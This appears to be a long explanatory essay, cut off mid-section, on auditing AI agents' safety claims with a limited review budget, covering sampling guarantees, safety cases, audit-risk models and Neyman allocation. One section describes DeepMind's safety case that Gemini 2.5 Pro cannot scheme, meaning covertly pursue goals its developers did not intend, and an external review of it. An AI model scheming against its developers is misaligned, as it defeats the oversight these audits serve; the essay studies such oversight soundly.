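# Adaptive auditing of safety claims under a limited review budget

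## What adaptive auditing is and what uniform sampling already gives

Adaptive auditing is a way of checking a large system with a limited number of reviews. The auditor reviews some of what the system has done and uses the results to decide what to review next. This is useful when a full check is impractical. For example, a company's ledger may hold millions of transactions, and an AI agent (a program that takes actions on its own, such as sending payments or deleting files) may log far more actions than anyone has time to read.

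The simpler alternative is uniform sampling, where the auditor picks items at random without using prior knowledge or the results of earlier reviews. This still supports a numerical guarantee about the whole system, so an adaptive plan is worth the extra trouble only if it gives something better for the same number of reviews.

### The basic terms

Suppose an AI agent has logged 100,000 actions and an auditor has time to review 500. High-risk actions (payments and deletions) make up 5,000 of the total, and 4% of them break the rules. The other 95,000 are routine, and 0.1% of those break the rules. The log therefore holds 200 high-risk failures and 95 routine ones, 295 in all, or 0.295% of actions. The auditor can see which actions are payments and deletions but does not know any of the failure rates.

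The agent's operator makes a *safety claim*, which is a statement about the system that evidence could refute. Here the claim is that fewer than 1% of the agent's actions break the rules. An *item* is one thing the auditor can review, in this case a single action. The *budget* is the number of reviews the auditor can do, in this case 500.

The choice of item needs care because it determines what the claim is about. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an example from Anthropic's summary of its Claude 2 model. Anthropic reported that the model gave a response more harmful than a reference refusal on four of 328 test prompts. It had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. The figures therefore support a claim about prompts but not one about responses, which are what users receive.

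An *allocation rule* sets which items the auditor reviews, or with what probability. Under *uniform sampling*, every item has the same chance of review, which in the example is 500 in 100,000, or 0.5%. A *risk-based allocation* gives a higher chance of review to items that seem more likely to fail, or more harmful when they do. The auditor might give 250 reviews to the high-risk actions and 250 to the routine ones, so that each payment or deletion has a 5% chance of review and each routine action about 0.26%. An *adaptive allocation* changes as results come in. The auditor might review 100 actions, find that two of the three failures were deletions, and shift the next 100 reviews towards deletions.

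A plan can be risk-based without being adaptive, though people often confuse the two. The 250/250 split uses a belief about risk that the auditor held before starting, so the auditor could list all 500 action numbers before opening any of them. Thompson (1989) makes the same distinction in *Stratified Adaptive Cluster Sampling*, noting that in conventional stratified sampling, which samples separately from groups of similar items, the surveyor can choose the entire sample before the survey begins. An auditor with no prior view of risk can still be adaptive by sampling uniformly at first and then sampling more heavily wherever failures turn up.

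Under any allocation rule, the auditor learns about failures only in the items they review. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) includes this limit in its model, where an AI system proposes a stream of decisions, each with a confidence score, and the auditor finds out whether a decision was wrong only by auditing it. If the rule never selects items from some part of the log, the auditor can be badly mistaken about that part and never get the evidence to correct the mistake.

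### The guarantee from uniform sampling

If a fraction p of items fail, n independent random draws all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. When p is 1%, this probability first drops below 5% at n = 299, where it is about 0.0495. When p is above 1%, the probability that all 299 pass is even lower. So an auditor who reviews 299 random items and finds no failures can support the claim that the failure rate is under 1% at 95% confidence.

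"95% confidence" means that if the true rate were 1% or more, this test would wrongly pass the system at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the claim has a 95% chance of being true, because that probability also depends on how plausible the claim was before the test.

For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The upper limit after n clean reviews is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to use it when reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. A clean series of 500 operations is compatible with a complication rate of up to 0.6%.

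Work on AI testing now uses the same arithmetic. Both Kaur and *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, give 299 as the number of clean trials needed for a limit of 1% and 2,995 for a limit of 0.1%. The last column below shows how little a budget of 500 helps in testing the stricter claims.

| Claim | Clean reviews needed at 95% confidence | Chance that 500 reviews find nothing when the true rate sits exactly at the limit |
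|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 29 | below 0.1% |
| Under 1% | 299 | 0.7% |
| Under 0.1% | 2,995 | 61% |
| Under 0.01% | 29,956 | 95% |

The derivation doesn't depend on where the failures are. All 295 could fall in one afternoon, be spread evenly across the log, or be among actions that everyone considers harmless, and a random draw would still hit one with probability 0.295%. Because the randomness comes from the auditor's own draw, the auditor doesn't need a theory of how the agent behaves and doesn't have to trust a risk score. If the auditor instead read the first 500 actions in the log, that sample would support the same conclusion only if early actions resembled later ones, which the sample itself can't show. Survey statisticians call reasoning that relies on the random draw "design-based", and Thompson (1989), in *Adaptive Cluster Sampling*, credits a 1934 paper by Jerzy Neyman with much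 of its influence on practice.

The guarantee still requires the draws to come from the population that the claim covers. Draws from the log meet this condition for claims about the log, but not for claims about next month's actions, which are a different population. The condition is harder to meet with test prompts. Kaur points out that a clean result on one distribution of prompts puts no limit on the failure rate under another, unless the tester can defend an assumption that links them.

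Independence can fail too. Test writers often produce prompts in families, as variations on one template, and a model that handles one member of a family will probably handle the rest. A standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average family size and ρ is the correlation within families. With ten prompts to a family and a correlation of 0.1, a set of 520 prompts carries about as much information as 274 independent ones, which is too few to support a claim of "under 1%". Adaptive probing is the extreme case. If an expert sends a model a hundred probes, basing each on the reply to the last, Kaur counts the whole sequence as one trial. Entering it in the formula as n = 100 would badly overstate the assurance.

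Finally, reviewers have to recognise failures when they see them. If they overlook half of all failures, 299 apparently clean reviews support only the claim that the failure rate is under 2%.

Uniform sampling of the agent's log puts about 25 of the 500 reviews on high-risk actions and 475 on routine ones. The auditor should expect to find about 1.5 failures, and will find none 23% of the time. The upper limit is 0.6% with no failures and about 0.95% with one, so either result supports the operator's claim. Two failures raise the limit to roughly 1.3%, which is too high to support it. The claim is true in this example, and the uniform audit supports it in about 57% of runs. The audit is much worse at showing the operator what is wrong, because more than a third of the time it finds none of the 200 bad payments and deletions.

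Random draws can also be used to bound the probability of problems that nobody has thought of. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) considers a developer who runs an AI system on tasks drawn at random from its expected use and sorts the failures into kinds. The paper's method puts an upper limit on the probability that the next task will produce a kind of failure not yet seen. The developer must be able to tell whether a new failure differs in kind from earlier ones, but doesn't need to list the possible kinds in advance. A targeted search can't provide this limit on its own, because it tests tasks where someone already suspected trouble.

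### Finding, measuring and deterring

Whether uniform sampling is good enough depends on what the audit is for. An auditor may want to find failures so that someone can fix them, to measure how common they are, or to deter the audited party from causing them. Each aim calls for a different allocation of the review budget.

An auditor who only wants to find failures should review the actions most likely to fail. In the example, using all 500 reviews on payments and deletions would find about 20 failures, compared with 1.5 under uniform sampling. But that audit would provide almost no evidence about the operator's claim. Its raw failure rate of 4% would estimate the rate for payments and deletions, not for the whole log, and its results would be the same whether the routine actions never failed or failed half the time.

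Hamlet and Taylor (1990) made this point about software in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*. Testers hunting for faults rightly choose unusual inputs, but those inputs are unlike the program's daily work, so passing tests on them is weak evidence about daily performance. Tests that copy typical use give stronger evidence about daily performance but may seldom hit a failure. Hamlet and Taylor still thought targeted testing was the only way to look for catastrophic failures so rare that ordinary use would reveal them too late.

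To estimate a rate, an auditor must give every item some chance of review and know what that chance was. The chances need not be equal, and favouring risky items in a well-chosen way can make the estimate more precise. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) discuss the common practice of testing an AI system on 10 to 50 cases, which the tester chooses along the way without a fixed rule. These cases can't test the system's average performance, because the tester has been looking for hard ones. Zhou and colleagues instead use them to test the claim that every sufficiently large subgroup of inputs meets a minimum standard, and hard cases are a sensible way to challenge that claim.

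Deterrence works through what the audited party expects, so it needs a real chance of review even for items that look safe.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US regulator that inspects public companies' auditors, has had to balance all three. According to its *Basics of Inspections*, the PCAOB picks most audits for inspection because it suspects a heightened risk of material misstatement, and picks the rest at random "to provide an element of unpredictability". The inspected firm has no say in the choice. The PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures* (2026) keep this mix of risk-based and random selection.

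Because of this mixture, the inspection results don't measure the firms' overall failure rate. The board publishes the percentage of inspected audits with serious deficiencies, which a reader could easily mistake for that rate. The PCAOB's *Inspection Data for U.S. Global Network Firms* includes a notice that the inspected audits are not a representative sample of each firm's work. Years earlier, Whitehouse (2015) reported that the PCAOB was studying whether to devote some inspections to randomly selected audits, and that its chairman, James Doty, had asked whether randomization would help it judge how widespread deficiencies were.

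### Where the methods come from

Accountants knew by 1933 that they could use random sampling as a cheap check, according to *Statistical Models and Analysis in Auditing* (National Research Council, 1988). They seem at first to have used it only to measure how often transactions broke a company's internal procedures, which is much the same as measuring how often an agent's actions break the rules.

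Errors in amounts of money were harder to estimate, because most entries in an account are correct. Across 55 sets of customer debts that one large firm supplied, the median error rate was 2.4%, even though researchers had picked those sets because they contained many errors. A sample of 100 entries from such an account would contain about two errors, and many samples contain none. The usual formula bases its margin of error on how much the sampled errors vary, so it gives a margin of zero for a sample with no errors, as if the auditor had shown the account to be perfect.

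In 1963, Kenneth Stringer of the accounting firm Deloitte, Haskins & Sells presented a sampling method he had developed with Frederick Stephan of Princeton. It gave a reasonable upper limit on the total error even when the sample contained no errors. It was apparently the first version of monetary-unit sampling, which gives every dollar the same chance of selection, so a $10,000 invoice is ten times as likely to be selected as a $1,000 one. This is a risk-based allocation with known probabilities, but it isn't adaptive, because the book values fix those probabilities before anyone checks an invoice.

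Adaptive designs came out of survey sampling, where rare, clustered things were difficult to survey. Thompson illustrates his version with a study area of 400 squares containing objects, which could be animals or mineral deposits. The surveyor picks 10 squares at random. Whenever a sampled square contains an object, the surveyor adds the neighbouring squares to the sample, and continues until no newly added square contains one. The sample grows to 45 squares.

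The plain average over all 45 squares is biased because finding one occupied square leads to sampling other occupied squares. Thompson kept the design and changed the estimate. Averaging only the original 10 squares removes the bias but discards the data from the other 35. A better estimate replaces each original square's count with the average over the connected group of occupied squares it belongs to. This is also unbiased, and for rare, clustered populations it can be far more precise than simple random sampling with the same effort. The advantage can disappear when the population isn't clustered.

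Software testers had a similar argument about whether knowledge of the system should direct the tests. In partition testing, the tester divides a program's possible inputs into classes that should behave alike and tries some from each class. Joe Duran and Simeon Ntafos found this nearly equal in value to testing random inputs, although almost everyone had expected it to be better and their assumptions seemed to favour partitions. Hamlet then used a different model and found random testing superior, by a margin that grew with the number of classes and with the confidence required. Hamlet and Taylor later reviewed these results and found that partitions do help when the tester draws them narrowly around expected failures and there is a good chance that failures occur. A partition that would expose every fault always exists, but the tester would already need to know the faults to draw it.

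## Stating the claim and ranking the places where it could fail

Auditors usually know something about where a system is likely to go wrong. Before they can use that knowledge, they need an exact claim, because claims that sound alike can fail in different places.

### Four kinds of claim

The operator claims that fewer than 1% of the agent's 100,000 logged actions break the rules. This claim is about an average rate, so a single violation doesn't refute it. To refute it, an auditor needs a random sample with more violations than chance could explain.

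The operator could instead promise a *floor for every sizeable group*. This claim says that in any group that makes up at least 5% of the log, at most 1% of actions break the rules. One such group with a higher rate makes the claim false, however well the agent does elsewhere. Payments and deletions make up exactly 5% of the log and 4% of them break the rules, so this claim is false even though the average claim is true. An auditor who suspected that group in advance could review 100 of its actions at random and would expect to find about four violations. If the group's true rate were 1%, the chance of finding four or more would be less than 2%.

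One confirmed case from any source, including a customer's complaint, refutes a *never* claim such as "the agent never deletes a customer's file without permission". Sampling can't prove such a claim, because even 500 random reviews that find no failures are consistent with a failure rate of 0.6%, or 600 actions in this log. The auditor would have to check every deletion or show that the agent's account can't delete customer files.

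The last kind is a limit on *severity-weighted harm*, which weights each failure by its cost. Suppose a bad payment or deletion costs $500 on average and a bad routine action costs $10. The 200 high-risk failures and 95 routine ones then cost $100,950, so a claim that rule-breaking cost less than $150,000 would be true. One more wrong payment of $200,000 would make the claim false but raise the failure rate by only a thousandth of a percentage point.

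Suppose the auditor reviews 500 random actions and finds one failure, in which the agent deleted a customer's file without permission at a cost of $40.

| Claim | What would refute it | What this audit shows |
|---|---|---|
| Average: under 1% of all actions fail | A random sample with too many failures | Supported, with an upper limit of about 0.95% |
| Group floor: at most 1% fail in every group of 5% or more | One sizeable group with a rate clearly above 1% | Open. About 25 reviews fell on payments and deletions, and at a 1% rate 25 reviews still find a failure 22% of the time |
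| Never: no unauthorised deletion of customer files | One confirmed case | Refuted |
| Harm: total cost under $150,000 | An estimated total clearly above the limit, or one loss larger than the limit | Open. A single $200,000 payment had only a 0.5% chance of entering the sample |

Financial auditors also separate how often a control fails from whether the failure does harm. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on audit sampling, an auditor who finds no deviations from a company's controls in 60 items may conclude that the deviation rate is acceptably unlikely to exceed 5%. But a deviation isn't necessarily a misstatement in the accounts, since a payment with no recorded approval may still have been proper. When auditors use one sample to test both the controls and the accounts, they have to evaluate deviations and misstatements separately.

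### Splitting a broad claim into sub-claims

A claim such as "this system is safe to deploy" is too broad for any single sample to test. Engineers break it down in a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), the developer typically writes the case before a major decision, an independent third party reviews it, and a board or regulator uses it to decide. AI developers are still working towards this. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but describes full safety cases as an aspiration.

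Google DeepMind published a safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model, and an outside team reviewed it: Barrett, Bloomfield, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. DeepMind's main claim was that the model lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend, which researchers call scheming. The argument has two parts:

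- To cause such harm, a model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, meaning an understanding of its own circumstances.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities. DeepMind's evidence was the model's results on tasks meant to stand in for them.

The argument's structure shows which errors would matter most. If the stealth tests were misleading, the argument could still rest on the model's lack of situational awareness. But if severe harm doesn't require both stealth and situational awareness, the model's poor results on both sets of tests would no longer show that it is safe.

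The reviewers found little evidence for that requirement. DeepMind supported it partly with the premise that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, which the reviewers judged to be an intuitive analogy with employees. One counterexample is enough to refute a claim that something cannot happen, so the reviewers looked for counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after a bad software deployment sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. Neither case involved exceptional stealth. The Knight Capital loss is below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but the CrowdStrike loss exceeds it.

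In safety engineering, a *defeater* is a recorded reason why a step in the argument might be false. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind. A possible defeater is unexpected turbulence higher up, which gives the auditor a reason to ask for test flights at altitude. The proposed card records how someone found the defeater, where it applies, how likely and how severe it is, what risk remains after any fix, and why the team pursued or dismissed it. The last entry is especially useful to a later auditor, because probably nobody has tested a concern that the team dismissed. Gohar and colleagues drew their criteria from 46 papers and tried the cards on two case studies, but they haven't tested whether the cards help other users find more problems.

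Some defeaters call for evidence that no sample of past actions can supply. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worked through a safety case for a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its product code. Their challenges to the take-down part of the case include the delay between detecting a problem and responding to it, and the code already in shipped products. Reading more of the agent's work wouldn't settle either point.

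Conditions need the same attention. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) has a separate category for claims that a system is safe only under specific constraints. If a claim holds only while a human approves large payments, "a human approves large payments" is a sub-claim that the auditor has to check. A claim can also hold only for a limited time. The DeepMind case relied on a lack of situational awareness, but Barrett's review team pointed out that developers are working to increase this ability because it makes an AI product more useful.

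A sub-claim can also be much narrower than the claim above it. The same reviewers judged that DeepMind's stealth tests moderately supported the claim that the model doesn't reliably show top human-level stealth on those tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacks such stealth in real use. To reach these ratings, they asked whether the tasks represented the ability, whether the model had clearly done badly on them, and whether the results would carry over to deployment. Running the same tasks more often would help answer only the second question.

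### Ranking the sub-claims

Checking every sub-claim thoroughly takes a lot of work. The DeepMind review took six people about four person-months of work. To decide where to start, an auditor can estimate how likely each sub-claim is to be false, how much harm would result if it were, and how much work it would take to check.

Suppose the agent's operator makes the harm claim, a total cost under $150,000, for next month. The auditor's guesses might look like this:

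| Sub-claim | Chance it is false | Loss if false | Hours to check | Expected loss per hour of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A filter stops every unapproved payment over $10,000 | 5% | $500,000 | 5 | $5,000 |
| At most 1% of payments and deletions break the rules | 40% | $100,000 | 20 | $2,000 |
| The log records every action | 2% | $300,000 | 10 | $600 |
| At most 0.2% of routine actions break the rules | 10% | $5,000 | 40 | $12.50 |

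The last column is the chance times the loss, divided by the hours. The payments and deletions sub-claim is the most likely to be false and has the largest expected loss, $40,000 compared with $25,000 for the filter. The filter still comes first because the auditor can test it in five hours by submitting trial payments. The 5% chance of failure is a guess, but the filter stays first unless that chance is below 2%.

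The calculation assumes that a check always reveals a false sub-claim and that finding it in time prevents the whole loss. It also treats the rows as independent, although the reviews of payments and routine actions both draw from the log. If the log is incomplete, those reviews sample from the wrong population, which is a good reason to check the log first.

Barrett's review team had no figures for losses, so they judged how much rigour the DeepMind case needed from severity, exposure and controllability, borrowing from a car industry framework. Exposure is how often the system operates where a failure could do harm, and controllability is how well someone could contain the failure. The team judged severity high, exposure possibly high and controllability uncertain, and concluded that the case needed rigorous evidence.

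### The financial auditor's model

Financial auditors have a formula for how much checking they need:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

*Audit risk* is the chance that the auditor approves accounts containing a material misstatement (one large enough to matter). PCAOB's *AS 1101* (2010) defines three related terms. *Inherent risk* is how susceptible an item in the accounts is to such a misstatement before the company applies any controls. *Control risk* is the chance that the company's controls fail to prevent or catch it in time. *Detection risk* is the chance that the auditor's own work then misses it. The auditor can change only detection risk, so they must do more or better checking when they assess the inherent or control risk as higher.

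The appendix to AS 2315 works through an example. The auditor accepts an audit risk of 5%, sets inherent risk at the maximum of 100%, and believes the controls would miss a material misstatement half the time. Detection risk can then be 10%, because 1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The auditor also expects broader checks, such as comparing this year's totals with last year's, to miss such a misstatement 30% of the time. That leaves an allowable risk of 33% for the detailed sample, since 0.3 × 0.33 is about 0.1.

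This cuts the number of clean reviews needed for a claim of "under 1%" from 299 to 110, because the allowed risk of wrongly accepting the claim rises from 5% to 33%. The random sample now provides only 67% confidence, and the rest of the assurance comes from the auditor's opinion of the controls and the broader checks. If the auditor put control risk at 10% and kept the other figures, the product would already be below 5%, and under AS 2315 the planned sample might be unnecessary.

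Those opinions are hard to verify. The International Federation of Accountants' *International Standard on Auditing 200* treats risk assessment as professional judgement that auditors can't measure precisely, and makes the formula optional. According to *2 risk assessment challenges*, from the British accountancy body ICAEW, results will vary because they depend on judgement. In the example above, a colleague who put control risk at 80% would want 157 clean reviews instead of 110. The formula also assumes that reviewers almost never miss a misstatement in an item they examine.

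Critics also object that multiplying the risks treats them as independent. Dusenbury, Reimers and Wheeler (2000), in *Research Summary 1*, describe two firms with identical controls, one of which is inherently riskier. Because more misstatements are likely at that firm, the same controls are more likely to miss one, and the auditor should assess its control risk as higher. If the auditor assumed 50% when the right figure was 80%, the plan with 110 reviews would leave an audit risk of about 8% instead of the intended 5%. An AI agent could have the same problem if its safety filter runs on the same model as the agent, because an instruction that causes the agent to err may also cause the filter to err.

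Auditors seem to allow for this to some degree. Messier and Austen (2000), in *Research Summary 2*, asked 124 senior auditors and managers to rate inherent and control risk in eight cases, and the two ratings were positively correlated. Dusenbury and colleagues also found that auditors took their earlier risk assessments into account when making later ones. These results suggest that auditors adjust in the right direction, but don't show whether they adjust by the right amount. It is therefore safer to use the formula to decide where more checking is needed than to calculate the confidence figure in the final report.

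### Where risk scores come from

The auditor uses the sub-claims to decide which parts of the argument to test. When a part covers thousands of actions, the auditor also needs a *risk score* for each action, a number available before review that predicts how likely the action is to fail.

Past failures can help rank the places where a claim could fail. Under International Standard on Auditing 200, auditors may use evidence from previous audits if they have checked whether any changes affect its relevance. Similarly, an agent's failures from last month may be a poor guide after a model update. Known failures also come mostly from places that someone checked, so if scores are trained on the audits they were used to choose, reviewers can keep returning to the same places.

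The auditor doesn't need a history of failures to use features known in advance. The same standard treats complex calculations and accounts that rely on uncertain estimates as inherently riskier. For the agent, useful features could include the type of action, the amount of money and whether the recipient is new. But features chosen to catch honest mistakes can miss deliberate wrongdoing. The US Securities and Exchange Commission warned in its statement *The Auditor’s Responsibility for Fraud Detection* that auditors who focus their risk assessment on error may overlook fraud.

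AI models can also report how confident they are in each answer. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, asked models for the probability that each answer was correct. Answers with higher confidence were usually right more often, but the probabilities were unreliable. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions that include images, all eight models were overconfident on average. The best calibrated, Claude Sonnet 5, overstated its accuracy by 10.1 percentage points, and the worst calibrated by 59.6.

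One AI model can judge another's work, but its scores may need to be supplemented with other features. In a simulation with 10,000 items, *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) combines three simulated judges' predictions with five observed features. One feature determines whether the human verdict on an item is nearly a coin toss or fairly predictable. Two of the judges give that feature no weight and the third gives it very little, so an auditor who used only their scores would have trouble telling which verdicts were hard to predict.

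### Likely to fail, uncertain and costly

People often use "risky" for items that are likely to fail, items whose outcome is uncertain, and items that would cause large losses if they failed. These can be different items. Suppose that the rules are broken by 95% of the agent's expense reports with a missing receipt, at $10 each, 50% of its refunds, at $100 each, and 1% of its payments to new suppliers, at $100,000 each.

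An auditor who wants to find as many failures as possible should review the expense reports, where 19 out of 20 reviews will find one. An auditor measuring the failure rate learns little from expense reports after the first few, because nearly all have the same result. If the groups are equally large, refunds need the most reviews, since their outcomes vary most. An auditor who wants to limit losses should start with the supplier payments, where the expected loss is $1,000 per payment, compared with $50 per refund and $9.50 per expense report.

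A low confidence score from a model can mislead an auditor who doesn't know what it measures. If the score is the probability that a yes-or-no answer is right, the most uncertain answers score 50%, and an answer that scores 5% is almost certainly wrong. The score doesn't account for how serious an error would be.

### Allocating human reviews by model confidence

In October 2026, Choi and colleagues tested whether unreliable confidence scores could still help an auditor measure accuracy. They took GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark; 80.54% of the answers were correct. They grouped the answers into strata by reported confidence, revealed the correctness of a random sample from each stratum, and weighted the results by stratum size. The accuracy estimate was close to unbiased even though the confidence scores were wrong, because the scores only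 determined the grouping.

They repeated this 5,000 times for each budget and compared three ways of dividing the reviews. With 200 reviews, dividing them equally among the strata produced a typical error of 4.56 percentage points. Dividing them in proportion to stratum size reduced this to 2.46 points. *Neyman allocation*, which gives more reviews to strata that are large and have mixed results, reduced it to 2.41 points, but it used the true variation in each stratum, which a real auditor wouldn't know in advance.

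The equal split, which Choi and colleagues call "uniform allocation", is different from uniform sampling. Because confidence scores were bunched together, the equal split put many reviews in small strata that barely affected the overall accuracy. Uniform sampling from all 8,000 answers would have had an error of about 2.8 points. Allocating 200 reviews proportionally across strata gave about the same error as 250 uniform reviews, while splitting 200 equally gave about the same error as only 75. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) avoids the problem by setting the boundaries so that each stratum holds about the same number of items, which makes equal and proportional allocation the same.

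Neyman allocation would have been worth about 260 uniform reviews, only ten more than proportional allocation. An adaptive audit that had to estimate the variation from its own results would therefore have gained very little. Choi and colleagues describe such a design, which reviews ten answers from each stratum and uses the results to allocate the rest. The gain could be larger where failure rates differ more between strata. The experiment also used questions with known answers, whereas people reviewing an agent's actions may disagree about whether it broke a rule.

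The study also tested AI judges to reduce human reviewing. Humans still had to check some answers to measure the judges' errors, which usually cancelled out the saving. Even if the judges cost nothing to run, only 6 of 56 pairings of a model with a judge needed fewer human reviews than direct random auditing on MMLU-Pro, and none did on MMMU-Pro. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, yet using it would have required four times as many human reviews. A judge that accepted every answer would have been right about 80.5% of the time without identifying any errors. An auditor can still use a judge's scores to form strata, because random human reviews within each stratum keep the estimate unbiased even when the judge is wrong.

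## Setting review probabilities to measure a failure rate

Random reviews within each stratum keep an estimate unbiased however the auditor divides the budget between strata, but some divisions make it much more precise than others.

### Neyman allocation

Suppose the auditor splits the 500 reviews of the agent's log between high-risk and routine actions. To estimate the overall failure rate, they multiply the failure rate in each group's sample by that group's share of the log, then add the results. If they find 5 failures in 123 high-risk reviews and none in 377 routine reviews, the estimate is 0.05 × 5/123 + 0.95 × 0, or about 0.20%, compared with a true rate of 0.295%.

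The variance of this estimate is its average squared distance from the true rate:

variance = W₁²σ₁²/n₁ + W₂²σ₂²/n₂

Here W is a stratum's share of the log, n is its number of reviews, and σ is the standard deviation of its results. If a fraction p of a stratum's actions fail, σ is √(p(1 − p)). This is zero when every action has the same result and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when half of them fail. (The formula leaves out a correction for drawing without replacement, which is tiny unless the auditor reviews a large part of a stratum.)

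One more review in a stratum reduces the variance of the estimate by about W²σ²/n². If this reduction is larger in one stratum than in the other, the auditor can improve the estimate by moving a review there. No move helps once Wσ/n is equal in both strata, so the best allocation, called Neyman allocation, makes the number of reviews in each stratum proportional to its size times its standard deviation.

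In the example, σ is 0.196 for high-risk actions and 0.032 for routine ones. The routine stratum is 19 times as large as the high-risk stratum, but its standard deviation is about a sixth as large, so it should get about three times as many reviews (377 versus 123).

| Reviews (high-risk / routine) | Expected failures found | Variance compared with uniform sampling | The same, if both groups fail at 0.3% |
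|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling (about 25 / 475) | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Neyman (123 / 377) | 5.3 | 0.54 | 1.21 |
| Even split (250 / 250) | 10.3 | 0.68 | 1.81 |
| Heavily targeted (450 / 50) | 18 | 3.1 | 9.0 |

Neyman allocation has a variance 46% lower than uniform sampling, so its 500 reviews give about the same precision as 930 uniform ones. The 450/50 split finds more than three times as many failures as the Neyman split, but it estimates the overall rate far less precisely than uniform sampling does, because only 50 reviews are drawn from the 95,000 routine actions.

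The auditor doesn't know the failure rates in advance, so has to guess the standard deviations. Moderate errors in these guesses do little harm, because the variance changes slowly near the optimum. The even split gives high-risk actions twice as many reviews as the optimum, but its variance is 32% lower than under uniform sampling.

A risk score that doesn't predict failure does more harm. If payments and deletions fail at the same 0.3% rate as other actions, the Neyman split has 21% more variance than uniform sampling, and the 450/50 split has nine times the variance of uniform sampling.

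To test the operator's claim of "under 1%", the auditor also needs an upper limit on the failure rate, and a lower variance doesn't guarantee a lower limit. After no failures in 377 routine reviews, the routine rate could still be almost 1% (at 97.5% confidence). After 5 failures in 123 high-risk reviews, the high-risk rate could be about 9%. Weighting these two limits by stratum size gives an overall limit of about 1.4%, which is too high to support the claim. This method is cautious, and a better one would give a lower figure. But an auditor mainly worried that routine actions might fail at close to 1% needs many routine reviews, and Neyman allocation has moved about 100 of them to high-risk actions.

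The best split also depends on what the auditor is measuring. Suppose the auditor wants to estimate the total cost of the agent's failures, and each failure costs exactly the earlier average of $500 for a high-risk action or $10 for a routine one. The standard deviation of the cost is then $98 per high-risk action and about 32 cents per routine action, so Neyman allocation assigns 471 of the 500 reviews to high-risk actions. The 450/50 split is close to ideal for this estimate, even though it was so bad for estimating the failure rate.

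### Inverse-probability weighting

The stratified estimate is a special case of *inverse-probability weighting*, which works for any set of known review probabilities, including a different one for every item. The auditor divides each result by that item's review probability, adds these up, and divides by the number of items in the log:

estimate = (1/N) × sum over reviewed items of y/π

where y is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and π is the item's review probability. An item enters the sum with probability π and then counts as y/π, so its average contribution is π × y/π = y. That holds for every item with some chance of review, so the estimate is unbiased.

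Under the Neyman split, a payment or deletion has a 2.46% chance of review and a routine action has a 0.40% chance. Each high-risk failure the auditor finds therefore counts as about 41 failures, and each routine one as about 252.

Without the weights, the auditor would expect to find 5.3 failures in 500 reviews and report a rate of about 1.06%. This is more than three times the true rate and would wrongly suggest that the operator's claim is false. Reviewing more actions in the same way wouldn't help. Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026) proved in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* that when cases are chosen based on how suspicious they look, a plain average of the audited cases can converge to the wrong value, however many are audited. They advise organisations to record the audit probability with every case, because the selection can't be corrected for later without it.

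An unbiased estimate is correct on average over many audits, but it can be far off in the one audit the auditor runs. Under the 450/50 split, each routine failure in the sample counts as 1,900 failures. In about 95% of audits, the 50 routine reviews find no failures, and the estimate is around 0.2%. In the other 5%, a single routine failure raises it to about 2.1%.

### Sampling in proportion to monetary value

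Financial auditors often know the recorded value of each item but not how likely it is to be wrong. If larger items tend to contain larger errors, the standard deviation of the error grows with value. Neyman's rule then suggests setting review probabilities in proportion to value, as monetary-unit sampling does.

Suppose the agent made $10 million of payments and the auditor draws 100 of those dollars at random. For each dollar drawn, the auditor calculates the fraction of its payment that was excessive. If 97 payments are correct and the other three were too high by 10%, 20% and 100% of their recorded value, the average is 1.3%, so the estimated total overpayment is $130,000. Dividing each error by the payment's value is inverse-probability weighting again, because a payment's chance of selection is proportional to its value. If every payment were too high by the same fraction, every draw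 would give the same answer and the estimate would have no variance.

The method works badly when a payment with a small recorded value has a large error. If the agent paid $50 on a $50,000 invoice, the 100 draws have a 0.05% chance of including that payment. If they did, the weighting would produce an estimated underpayment of about $100 million, ten times the total of all the payments. A payment missing from the ledger cannot be selected, so no weighting can account for it. Auditors who suspect understated or missing entries need to sample from another source, such as suppliers' invoices.

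### Combining predictions with reviews

An auditor may also have a cheap prediction for every item, such as an AI judge's verdict on each action. They can use the predictions for the whole log and the reviews to correct them:

estimate = average over all items of [f + (y − f)/π if reviewed, or f if not]

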